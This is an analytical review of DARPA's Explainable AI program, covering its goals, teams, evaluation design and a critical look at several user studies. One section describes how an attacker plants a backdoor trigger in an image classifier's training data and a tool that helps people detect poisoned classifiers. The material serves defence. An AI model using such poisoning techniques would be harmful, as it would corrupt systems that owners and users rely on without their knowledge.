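# How the managers and research teams of DARPA's explainable AI program judged it, and how outsiders did

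## What the program promised and who assessed it

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making an AI system's decisions understandable to people. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the US Department of Defense, ran its Explainable Artificial Intelligence program from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams from universities and companies built machine-learning systems that could explain their behavior to users, and a twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. As the program ended, its managers and several of its teams published accounts of how it had gone, many of them in one issue of the journal *Applied AI Letters*.

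President Eisenhower created DARPA in 1958 in response to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. The agency works largely through outside teams. A program manager designs a research program, chooses teams from among the bidders and oversees them until the term ends. DARPA calls the teams it funds "performers." David Gunning, the program manager who launched XAI, had more than thirty years of experience in the field and, during an earlier tour at DARPA, had managed the project that produced Siri.

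### Why opaque models worried the agency

The first AI programs reasoned by explicit rules, and a programmer could print out the chain of rules behind any conclusion. They also broke easily. People could never quite specify the knowledge in the right way, Gunning said in *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article in the magazine of AFCEA, a military electronics association. Machine learning, in which a computer fits a mathematical model to large numbers of examples, worked far better but left no readable chain of rules.

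Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, show where the readability goes with a toy model that predicts rent from a flat's area (x₁) and its number of bedrooms (x₂). The simple version is 2.1x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 500, and anyone who sees a few outputs can tell that bigger flats cost more. The other version first mixes the two inputs into intermediate quantities:

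z₁ = 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 232

z₂ = 1.4x₁ + 2.8x₂ − 500

It then computes the rent as 0.2z₁ − 0.4z₂ − 125. Few people will notice that the rent in this version falls as the flat grows, though a line of algebra reduces the calculation to 28.6 − 0.48x₁ − 0.96x₂. A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most recent advances in AI, may have thousands or millions of intermediate quantities like z₁ and z₂, and the steps between them do not simplify to one formula.

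DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes two users. One is an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items for further investigation. Such software often raises false alarms, which the analyst has to weed out. The other is an operator who tests a new autonomous vehicle and must decide which missions to give it, often under conditions its designers did not plan for. Gunning told AFCEA that when an unmanned vehicle comes back from a long mission, its operator will want a debriefing on why it turned around.

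### Four terms

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. Gunning's example for AFCEA was an image classifier that had learned to tell wolves from huskies. When researchers highlighted the regions behind each "wolf" classification, the highlights fell on the snow. All the wolf photographs had snow in them and none of the husky photographs did, so the classifier was usually right but would mislabel a husky photographed in snow.

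Someone who saw only the correct answers would probably assume that the classifier used the animal's face or fur. That assumption is a mental model, a person's own picture of how a system works and what it will do. Someone who saw the highlighted snow would have a more accurate mental model and would know which answers to doubt. DARPA called this appropriate trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

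Engineers can also produce a post hoc explanation, which is made afterward for a model that wasn't built to be understandable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update (Gunning, 2017), includes an example in which one network recognizes a bird and another generates the explanation that it is a Downy Woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. That explanation can be true of the bird without describing how the first network reached its answer. The same problem can arise when engineers train a decision tree, a readable sequence of yes-or-no tests, to imitate a complex model. Gunning acknowledged to AFCEA that such an imitation may not match the exact algorithm inside the black box.

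Researchers test whether an explanation helps people by running a user study, an experiment in which people use a system, usually with and without explanations. In *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos*, Roy, Nourani and colleagues (2021) asked people to decide whether an activity had taken place in a cooking video. The system might answer "yes" to a question about cutting a carrot and add that the cutting happened between seconds 12 and 45, with a probability of 0.72. The explanation helps if people who see the added line do better than people who see only the "yes".

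### The five promises of 2016

DARPA published its call for proposals on August 10, 2016, and Gunning briefed prospective bidders the next day. The agency wanted revolutionary advances and ruled out proposals that would mainly make incremental improvements to existing practice. Its promises can be summarized in five points.

1. More explainable models without loss of accuracy. The program would create new or modified machine-learning techniques whose models people could understand more easily, "while maintaining a high level of learning performance". That wording leaves room for a small loss, and DARPA assumed an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability.
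2. Users who understand the systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. In his slides for bidders, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions that users of the day could not answer, among them "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" Users of the new systems would know. Enabling them to correct a system's errors as well was "extra credit".
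3. A psychological model of explanation. One team would summarize the existing theories within a year, then write a computational model, meaning software that could predict how well a given explanation would work, and check its predictions against the other teams' results.
4. Evaluation on data analysis and autonomy problems. In data analysis, a system would pick out events of interest in a mixture of video, images and other records. In autonomy, a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and reward which actions to take, would carry out simulated missions. The evaluator would also measure existing techniques, as a baseline.
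5. A software toolkit at the end. Performers would hand over libraries and toolkits with their source code, and DARPA hoped for an open architecture into which later developers could plug parts of their own.

The third and fifth promises were deliverables with due dates, so anyone can check whether they arrived. It is harder to hold anyone to the first two. DARPA called measuring the effectiveness of explanations a research challenge in its own right, and for the first phase it asked each bidder to propose a way to do it. It also conceded that the full list of desired abilities might be unattainable.

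DARPA's second promise was to end users, who use explanations to make decisions. Slides from a July 2021 briefing at the National Academies distinguish them from developers, who use explanations to refine a system, and from regulators, who need to know that decisions comply with the rules. An explanation that helps an engineer find a bug is useful, but it does not fulfil the promise to end users.

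### Teams, evaluator and phases

Gunning told bidders to expect eight to twelve development teams, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose eleven. At those rates, four years of work would have cost between $35 million and $88 million, not counting the psychology team and the evaluation.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, *AI Magazine*, 2019) described what each team was building. Some teams modified deep networks to learn features people could recognize. Others used models with a more readable structure, or treated a finished model as a black box and inferred a simpler one from its behavior.

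| Team | Principal investigators, 2019 | Problem area | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Trevor Darrell | both | deep networks with modular parts, or with a second network that explains |
| Charles River Analytics | Brian Ruttenberg, Avi Pfeffer | both | causal models learned by experimenting on a trained system |
| UCLA | Song-Chun Zhu | both | graphs of parts, causes and goals |
| Oregon State | Alan Fern | autonomy | game-playing agents with an interface for people who test them |
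| PARC | Mark Stefik | autonomy | simulated drones explained through a model of human cognition |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | autonomy | explainable reinforcement learning |
| SRI International | Mohamed Amer, Giedrius Burachas | data analysis | answers about images, with visual evidence |
| Raytheon BBN | Bill Ferguson | data analysis | answers about images, with several forms of explanation |
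| UT Dallas | Vibhav Gogate | data analysis | readable probability models for video |
| Texas A&M | Xia Hu | data analysis | simple models that mimic deep ones |
| Rutgers | Patrick Shafto | data analysis | examples chosen to teach the user what a model has inferred |

The psychology team worked from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, with partners at the company MacroCognition and at Michigan Technological University. William Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists its members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and Clancey himself. The team published its summary of the literature, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues), in February 2019, with a bibliography of some sixty pages.

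DARPA gave the evaluation to the Naval Research Laboratory, a government body outside the competing teams, where David Aha led the work. With the psychology team's help, the laboratory prepared a template for the experiments. Each study would test a system with full explanations, with partial explanations and with none, alongside a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. This design is sound because comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and comparing it with the state-of-the-art system shows whether making it explainable reduced its accuracy. The experimenters would also rate the explanations against set criteria, measure users' satisfaction, mental models and task performance, and assess whether users trusted the system when they should.

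The first phase lasted eighteen months from May 2017, and each team demonstrated its system on a problem of its own choosing. The second phase lasted thirty months and was for comparing the systems. In 2016 DARPA wanted all the teams in an area to face common problems, which the evaluator would define after working with them. By 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote of problems "selected by the system developers and the XAI evaluator", and their schedule no longer included the words "common problems". It also replaced the earlier schedule's computational model of explanation with a "theoretical" one. The first change matters more to a reader of the assessments, because if every team works on its own problem, one method may get better results than another only because its task was easier.

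### The assessments and their authors

Gunning wrote the managers' assessment, *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective*, with Eric Vorm, Jennifer Yunyan Wang and Matt Turek. It appeared in volume 2, issue 4 of *Applied AI Letters*, dated December 2021. The same four people were the issue's guest editors, so they also edited the papers in which the research teams judged their own parts of the program. The journal did use referees, as the manuscript of Roy and colleagues carries a notice of full peer review. Referees can catch faulty statistics, but they have no way of knowing which studies a team left out.

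The performers' papers in the issue are of different kinds. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) review a series of their own experiments at Oregon State in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. Fern, who led the project, is one of the twelve authors. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) do the same for PARC, where Gunning had once been a program director, in *Explaining autonomous drones*. Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2022) call *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* a retrospective analysis. Its seventeen authors include the lead researchers from Raytheon BBN and its university partners. Roy and colleagues, including Gogate, report the lessons of the UT Dallas project.

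Other contributions lean further toward advocacy or description. *Abstraction, validation, and generalization for explainable artificial intelligence* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2021) proposes the Rutgers team's own theory, Bayesian Teaching, as a framework for the whole field. The theory treats an explanation as an act of communication that shifts the listener's beliefs. *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Clancey and Hoffman, 2021), from the psychology team, compares the program with older research on tutoring software, which had met many of the same difficulties. *XAITK* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2021) describes the toolkit. One of its authors, Anthony Hoogs, was at Kitware, a company that was a partner in the Berkeley team.

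Druce and colleagues, the Charles River team, published their review separately as a preprint in June 2021 and identified themselves as participants in the program. Two of them, David Jensen and Michael Littman, were the project's university partners.

All of these are self-assessments by people DARPA had employed or paid, many of whom could reasonably hope for more of its money. They are still useful because nobody else knows what a team tried first, what it abandoned, or which result made it change course. Some authors also reported findings that went against their own interest. Ferguson and colleagues found only limited benefits from showing users a fixed explanation beside each answer, and Stefik and colleagues report a small effect in a study of their own. Their funding depended on explanations being useful, so they had no motive to invent such findings. That makes the findings easier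 to believe than the same authors' praise for what they built next.

That praise needs more caution. A team that picks its own task, measure and comparison has many chances to end up with a test that suits its system, even if it is honest. Its aim can also change. Ferguson and colleagues began by treating explanations as something a system displays and finished by treating them as something a user edits to change the system's behavior. That may well be progress, but success at the later aim does not show that the team met the earlier one.

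The authors were poorly placed to judge whether anyone else would use the results. The papers appeared online between September 2021 and January 2022, within months of the program's end, when outside developers had barely had time to try the software. A team can report that it released its code, but only later evidence from people with no stake in the program can show whether they installed it or preferred methods from elsewhere.

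## The managers' account

In July 2021, a few months before the journal issue appeared, Matt Turek briefed the National Academies on what the program had learned. He was one of the four managers who wrote the retrospective, and DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational testing office, lists him as project lead. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek drew six lessons from the teams' user studies and illustrated the program's work with four examples. He gave almost no numbers for the lessons, but the examples can be checked in detail against published papers.

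### The 12,700 participants

Turek counted 12,700 participants in the teams' studies. About 10,800 of them worked through an experiment on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. A researcher guided each of the other 1,900 through the experiment, in person or over Zoom.

Unsupervised studies are cheap enough to be large, and large studies can detect small differences. Suppose each person in two groups answers one question, and about 70% get it right. With 500 people in each group, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than six percentage points, but with 20 in each, a gap of 15 points would not be unusual. However, researchers can't see whether a remote participant read the explanation or clicked past it, and few of these participants are intelligence analysts or drone operators.

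A supervised study lets researchers train people for longer, recruit specialists and watch where they get confused. It also costs more per person, so the samples are smaller, and people may judge a system more favorably when someone who built it is watching. A supervised study still needs to compare the same system with and without explanations, as the Naval Research Laboratory's template required.

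The impressive total combines experiments on many different systems, averaging roughly 1,150 people for each of the eleven development teams, so it doesn't make any single result more certain. Three of Turek's four examples involved human participants, and those studies had 8, 15 and 20 people.

On the slide with the lessons, Turek cites one document, a May 16, 2019 report on the Phase 1 evaluations, written by Ben Glickenhaus and Justin Karneeb of Knexus Research and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory. The program page, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists pilot studies in May 2018 and full Phase 1 evaluations expected that November. The cited evidence therefore comes from the phase in which each team chose its own problem, and it predates most of the thirty months of work that followed. Turek gives no effect sizes and doesn't say how many studies support each lesson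 or how many contradict it. According to *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023), the program's researchers shared DARPA's view that such measurement is hard and thought future research should learn more from psychology and sociology.

### Preference and understanding

Turek's first lesson is that users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions over systems that don't. Later writers repeat this as settled. For example, the review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents it as something the program established. The lesson is useful because people may refuse to work with a system they dislike. But DARPA had promised that users would understand their systems, and a person can like an explanation without learning anything from it.

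Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this directly in *Beyond Satisfaction*. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension, to get the most money over their lives. Everyone practiced on ten cases and then took a test of ten more without help. During practice, one group of 63 saw only the correct answers. A second group of 63 also got explanations with no information in them, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The remaining 63 got real reasons, such as that the person will live long and should file later to increase the monthly payments.

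On the test, people who had read the real reasons were off by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 for those who had read the empty ones and 2.87 for those who had read no explanations. Yet the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the software, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so no one could have told the useful explanations from the useless ones by the satisfaction scores alone.

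The experiment also raises doubt about the preference itself. Shymanski and colleagues had expected even empty explanations to please people more than none, but neither empty nor useful explanations made a significant difference to satisfaction with the practice session. Each participant saw only one version, so people might still have chosen explanations if offered both. Some ratings were related to performance, as people who thought the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39). The researchers think people feel satisfied when they do well, whatever explanation they had.

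Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, studied the effect of partly wrong explanations. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a highlight on the stretch the AI had supposedly used. Depending on the participant, the highlight overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new graphs.

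| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

More than a third of the people with the worst explanations thought they understood the AI, although as a group they predicted it only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. At 85% overlap, the correlation was near zero for most questions. Users of a real system usually can't check whether its explanations are correct, so they can't know whether their sense of understanding is reliable. Even with fully correct highlights, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used.

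People can even prefer the explanation that helps them less. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) describes an experiment with a self-driving car simulator in which participants rated explanations in ordinary language as more useful than decision trees, but performed better with the trees. Both differences were highly significant. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) cites further research in which trust, confidence and perceived understanding did not predict how well people decided.

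Turek's finding about preference is therefore weak evidence that people understand the system. A designer can infer from it that people will probably welcome explanations. To test whether they understand the system, the designer has to give them a task, such as predicting its next answer. The psychology team studied how best to do this.

### When explanations help

Four of Turek's lessons concern the conditions under which explanations improve people's work. One is that the task must be hard enough, since a person who can easily do it alone, or check the AI's answer at a glance, has no use for an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), a study from outside the program, supports this. Participants chose between doing a task with the AI's suggestion for 100 gold credits and doing it with an explanation added, at a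 price that shifted with their choices. They valued the explanation more when the task was harder.

That experiment measured what people would give up for an explanation, which tests preference better than a questionnaire does but still tests only preference. Turek's version is also weak because researchers can blame any failure on an easy task unless they say beforehand how hard the task must be. The lesson would be stronger if a team had varied the difficulty of one task and found the point at which its explanations began to help.

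Turek also concluded that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, and particularly valuable for edge cases, the unusual inputs on which systems often fail. But their effect on the AI's correct answers matters too. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and its user accepts every answer. If explanations expose all ten errors but also lead the user to reject twelve correct answers, the user ends up worse off. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, report that in earlier work at Rutgers, saliency maps had helped people spot an image classifier's errors, while well-chosen examples had helped them recognize when it was right.

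*A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (2021) summarizes an experiment on software that answers questions about pictures as showing that explanations improve accuracy when the system is wrong. The original paper, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), reports a more mixed result. Its 90 participants rated explanations and used them to predict what the system would do. The explanations they rated as more helpful did help them when the system was accurate, but were more misleading when it was inaccurate. Turek gives no figures for edge cases, which are hard to study because they are rare.

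The effort of reading an explanation can cancel its benefit. Turek calls this cognitive load and says that it can hinder performance, but again gives no figures. Vasconcelos et al. tested a related prediction in the same experiment and found, as predicted, that people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand. In the car simulator, some participants saw explanations in the form of a computer program. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* reports that people with little programming experience were often confused by them, and that one called them "functionally useless". A designer would benefit most from an estimate of how many seconds an explanation takes to read and how many errors it has to prevent to be worth that time.

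Turek's remaining lesson here is "Measures can change over time". He does not say which measures change, in which direction or over what period. Learning is one obvious cause. Baer and colleagues found that the group that saw fully correct highlights did detectably better than guessing only from the seventh practice round, so an experiment that stopped after five rounds would have found no difference from guessing. People can also become less confident. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and others in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. Both changes took place within a single sitting. An analyst or a vehicle operator would use a system for months, and might come to read its explanations better or stop reading them.

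### The car that takes advice

An advisable system can take advice from its user and change its behavior accordingly. Turek calls it the dual of an explainable system because it receives explanations instead of giving them. His last lesson is that advisability improves trust "significantly beyond explanations alone". The evidence is a driving system from UC Berkeley. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system was built and tested. The trust study appeared in 2020, so it can't have been part of the 2019 evaluation report.

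The system drives in four steps. One network divides the camera image into objects such as cars, road and pedestrians. Another writes a sentence about what matters in the scene, such as "The road is wet". A third turns that sentence into a command, such as "Slow down", and a fourth turns the command into a path and speed for the next three seconds. The sentence therefore affects how the car drives, unlike the woodpecker explanation, which was produced after the decision.

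Kim and colleagues trained it on 77 hours of dashcam video, along with descriptions that people had written, from a driving instructor's point of view, of what the driver did and why. They measured how far its predicted path lay from the one the human driver took. A comparison system given only simple commands such as "turn" had a median error of 1.35 meters. Adding the written advice to the training reduced this to 0.81 meters, and adding the network that recognizes objects reduced it further to 0.65. When the researchers withheld the car's current speed from the systems, the written advice reduced the error much less, from 2.28 meters to 2.14.

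Turek says that advice improved safety as well as trust. Here "advice" has a different meaning, a remark made while the car is driving. In a simulator, the car failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at a stop marking on the road. When the researchers told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign", it failed less often. This shows that the car can act on a correct remark, but the researchers tried only true ones. A passenger who has to point out a red light has also already done the part of the job that the car got wrong.

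Kim and colleagues recruited 20 people online for the trust study and divided them into two groups of ten, according to their *Supplemental Material* (2020). One group saw only how the car behaved. The other saw its behavior with explanations, and then saw it before and after it received advice. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 5. Explanations alone raised trust slightly, and the demonstration with advice raised it significantly.

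People who have watched a car fail, follow advice and then succeed have good reason to trust it more, because it now drives better. The study doesn't separate that effect from the value of being able to give advice. The researchers could have done so by showing another group a car that improved by the same amount without advice. A higher trust rating is also not the same as the appropriate trust that DARPA wanted, since people should trust this car less in heavy rain.

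### Explanations for different people

Turek argues that the right explanation depends on who needs it and when. He uses a chart from a 2019 *Science Robotics* article by Gunning, Stefik and others. The chart follows a system from concept and prototype through testing and acceptance to use in the field. The AI experts who design and debug the system need explanations first, along with the task specialists who test it. Service members and other end users need them later, as do the commanders and regulators who review what the system did. End users may want to justify a past decision as well as get help with the next one, while regulators look at the whole pattern of decisions.

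Different people need to know different things about the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Its engineer needs to know that it relies on snow, and can then add photographs of huskies in snow to the training data. A user needs to know whether to believe its answer about the animal in front of them. A regulator needs to know how often snow leads it to a wrong answer across thousands of animals. A saliency map for one photograph might help the engineer or the user, but it would be of almost no use to the regulator.

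Turek's division of audiences into developers, end users and regulators is sensible, and Folke and colleagues similarly complain that computer scientists had mostly built explanations for other computer scientists. But Turek supports the division with argument, and reports no experiment that gave all three groups the same explanation and found they needed different ones. He labels the chart "notional". His own X-ray example makes the division less clear, because he recommends the same explanations to developers checking the system and radiologists using it.

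### Guided Zoom

DARPA had assumed that explainability would reduce accuracy somewhat. Turek's first example is a technique that used explanation methods to make a classifier more accurate. He credits it to UC Berkeley's work for the program. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Boston University and two Italian institutions, acknowledges the program's support.

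Guided Zoom builds on the fact that a classifier's second or third guess is often right when its first is wrong. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, an ordinary network's first guess was correct 86.9% of the time, and its top five guesses included the correct breed 98.9% of the time. Guided Zoom checks whether the network had good evidence for each of its leading guesses.

To prepare, the researchers take the training photographs that the network classifies correctly. They use a saliency method to find the spot that most influenced the answer, perhaps a bird's head, and cut out a small square around it. They black out that spot, do the same for the next most influential one, perhaps the tail, and then repeat the process once more. A second network learns to name the species from these cut-outs alone, so it learns what good evidence for each species looks like.

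When a new photograph arrives, the first network proposes its top three or five candidates. For each one, the saliency method finds the three spots that most favor it, and the second network judges them. The candidate's final score is

score = 0.4p + 0.3q₁ + 0.2q₂ + 0.1q₃

where p is the probability that the first network gave the candidate and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the probabilities that the second network gives it from the three cut-outs. The paper has a photograph of a yellow-breasted chat that the first network takes for a yellow-throated vireo. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that it gives the vireo 0.5 and the chat 0.4. If the vireo's cut-outs score 0.3 each and the chat's score 0.8 each, the totals are 0.38 for the vireo and 0.64 for the chat, and the system corrects itself.

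Turek gives results for three collections of photographs. The last three columns convert them into errors.

| Photographs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 82.3% | 85.0% | 17.7% | 15.0% | 15% |
| 120 dog breeds | 86.9% | 88.3% | 13.1% | 11.7% | 11% |
| 100 aircraft variants | 87.5% | 88.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% | 11% |

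Bargal and colleagues report slightly higher figures for dogs and aircraft, 88.4% and 89.1%. The method removed between a ninth and a seventh of the errors, which is a solid gain given that it needs no extra labels. The gain was smaller when the researchers started from a stronger network already designed to attend to several parts of an image. With that network, the error on birds fell from 13.5% to 12.3%, a reduction of 9%.

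Explanation may not have caused the gain in accuracy. Guided Zoom adds a second network and several close-up views, and either could raise accuracy by itself. The paper doesn't compare it with a version that uses cut-outs from random places, which would have shown how much the saliency maps contributed. The technique is evidence for DARPA's promise of more explainable models that stay accurate, but nobody looked at the maps during the test, so it doesn't show whether users understood anything.

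### Finding poisoned classifiers

An attacker who can tamper with a classifier's training data can plant a backdoor by adding a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the training images. The trained classifier then puts any image with that mark into a class the attacker chose. It works normally on images without the mark, so the owner may never notice. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) presents a tool to help people find such classifiers. The tool alters images to bring out what the classifier responds to. If the classifier is poisoned, suspicious patches of color tend to appear, and the user can test whether adding such a patch to other images changes the classifier's answers.

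Fifteen people with a computer science background tried to sort 50 classifiers into clean and poisoned ones, after seeing ten with the answers given. Five used the full tool and were right 89% of the time. Five used a version with cruder images and were right 68% of the time. The last five used saliency maps of ordinary images and were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The maps failed because ordinary images don't contain the trigger, so the maps couldn't highlight it.

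The comparison between the two versions of the tool is fairer, because both of those groups could test their suspicions, unlike the saliency group. With five people in each group, one unusually careful participant could move their group's average by several points. Sun and colleagues also used the simplest of four sets of classifiers, and note that their method doesn't apply directly to triggers other than patches, such as a filter over the whole image.

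Turek claims that a person with the tool did better than the automated systems of September 2020. None of the three groups in the user study was an automated system, so the study can't support that. It does support the more modest claim that people with some training in machine learning can find a hidden fault when they have a tool made for the purpose. In Turek's scheme these people are developers and testers.

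### Radiologists and the X-ray classifier

The chest X-ray study comes closest to the promise DARPA made to end users, because its participants were doctors judging the kind of image they work with. Turek says the Rutgers team worked with GE Healthcare on a network that detects pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Pneumothorax is a common battlefield injury. For the study, Folke and colleagues recruited seven radiology residents and one medical student.

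Their explanations used Bayesian Teaching, which selects examples as a teacher would. The rule for choosing them is

P(D | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | D) × P(D)

Θ is the AI's answer for the X-ray in question, and D is a possible set of examples. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who had seen only those examples would reach the AI's answer, and P(D) lets the teacher favor some kinds of set in advance. Each set had four X-rays: one in which the AI had correctly found a pneumothorax, one in which it had correctly found none, and one mistake of each kind. The researchers drew 10,000 sets at random and used one that led the learner to the AI's answer with near certainty. That learner was software, a copy of the AI's final stage trained on the four examples. The experiment had to find out whether the same examples teach a doctor.

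In the first part, participants gave their own diagnosis, studied the four examples and the saliency maps, and predicted what the AI had concluded. By design, the AI was wrong in four of the eight cases. Participants predicted its conclusion correctly in six of the eight on average, compared with four for guessing. Their own diagnoses were much weaker. On a scale of 100, they rated a pneumothorax only about 21 points more likely when there was one than when there wasn't. This is the basis for Turek's statement that the radiologists could predict the algorithm better than the condition.

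Nobody made predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. Doctors might also have done well simply because they could nearly read the AI's answer off the saliency map. The map showed the probability the AI gave to a pneumothorax at each point, and the AI reached its answer by checking whether enough points had a high probability, so a large bright area suggested that it had found one.

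In the second part, participants saw the AI's answer and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images. They did this for eight X-rays with examples and saliency maps and for eight with saliency maps only. They certified the AI more often when it was right (46 of 64 cases) than when it was wrong (25 of 64), which Folke and colleagues call appropriate trust. But the examples that Bayesian Teaching selected had no reliable effect on this difference. They also add four X-rays and five maps to study for each decision, and Folke and colleagues themselves identify limited expert time as the profession's bottleneck.

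The doctors mostly certified the AI when they agreed with its diagnosis, which they could have done without seeing any explanation. In 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a wrong answer, they said they did so because they agreed with the AI.

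## Oregon State University: from no best explanation to a review procedure

Alan Fern's team at Oregon State University wanted people to judge an agent by its reasoning, not just by whether they agreed with its decisions, so they could decide when to let it act for them. DARPA gave the team $7.1 million over four years, according to the university's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2021). The researchers worked with strategy games, in which each decision affects the next, and recruited people with no training in AI.

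In their review, Dodge and colleagues describe a progression from an inconclusive first study to a procedure that worked. The progression looks less tidy in the full reports of the separate studies, which also contain several numbers missing from the review.

### The 4-Towers study

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) describe the first study in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a small game, 4-Towers, in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and must attack an object in one of them each turn. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. Whenever it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

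The agent estimates how many points each possible attack will eventually bring, counting distant points for less than near ones, and picks the attack with the highest estimate. A single number per attack gives no reasons, so the team trained six networks, one for each type of reward. The agent's estimate is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here, s is the situation and a is the attack. The six terms are the points the agent predicts for damaging enemy forts, destroying enemy forts, damaging friendly forts, destroying friendly forts, damaging towns or cities, and destroying towns or cities. Reward bars show these terms as a bar chart for each attack.

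In a made-up example, the agent expects 81 points from attacking a weak enemy fort and 45 from attacking a strong one. The bars might show that the 81 consists of 21 for damage, 100 for destruction and −40 for later harm to friendly forts, while the 45 consists of 50, 10 and −15. A viewer can then see that the agent chooses the weak fort because of the points it expects for destroying it. The agent actually chooses by adding up these numbers, so reward bars aren't a post hoc explanation.

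The team also made saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time, for example turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and measuring how much the agent's estimates changed. The brightest objects on the map are those whose changes affected the estimates most.

The 124 participants were almost all students, none of them in computer science. One group saw only the game, while the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. For each of the same 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers marked these descriptions with a rubric that gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximizing its score, with small additions for finer points and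 small deductions for mistakes.

On the written accounts, people who had seen both explanations did clearly better than people who had seen none (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap about once in 200 experiments). Neither explanation alone produced a clear improvement. But when Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, people who had seen the reward bars did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The maps had a weaker effect, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.086). Each explanation probably helped a little, but with about 30 people in a group, only their combined effect was large enough to detect.

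Anderson and colleagues think the explanations also taught different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximized its score, 36 had seen the bars. The bars show expected score, and the rubric gave a quarter of the marks for mentioning it, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. A subtler finding is more convincing. The agent expected heavy penalties for hitting its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these estimates during training, when it sometimes attacked at random, and it kept them after the random attacks stopped. Only eight people noticed this error, which the researchers called paranoia, and all eight had seen the bars. If the bars made no difference, that would happen about once in 256 tries.

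The evidence that the saliency maps had a special strength is weaker. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, and ten of them had seen the maps. But about half of all participants saw the maps, so ten or more of the 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

### Why the predictions were erratic

Participants chose among four objects, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanation predicted the attack correctly, so explanations could not help much. On two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than guessing. For one of these two, everyone who saw only reward bars predicted the wrong target. That decision depended mainly on the agent's own health, and the bars did not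 show how much health mattered.

On three more decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. One participant with no explanation got the sixth decision right by assuming the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations considered the tank's health, then which units were friends or enemies, then the enemies' health, and got it wrong. People with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. At every decision, they needed more extra time than the bars and the maps had each added separately.

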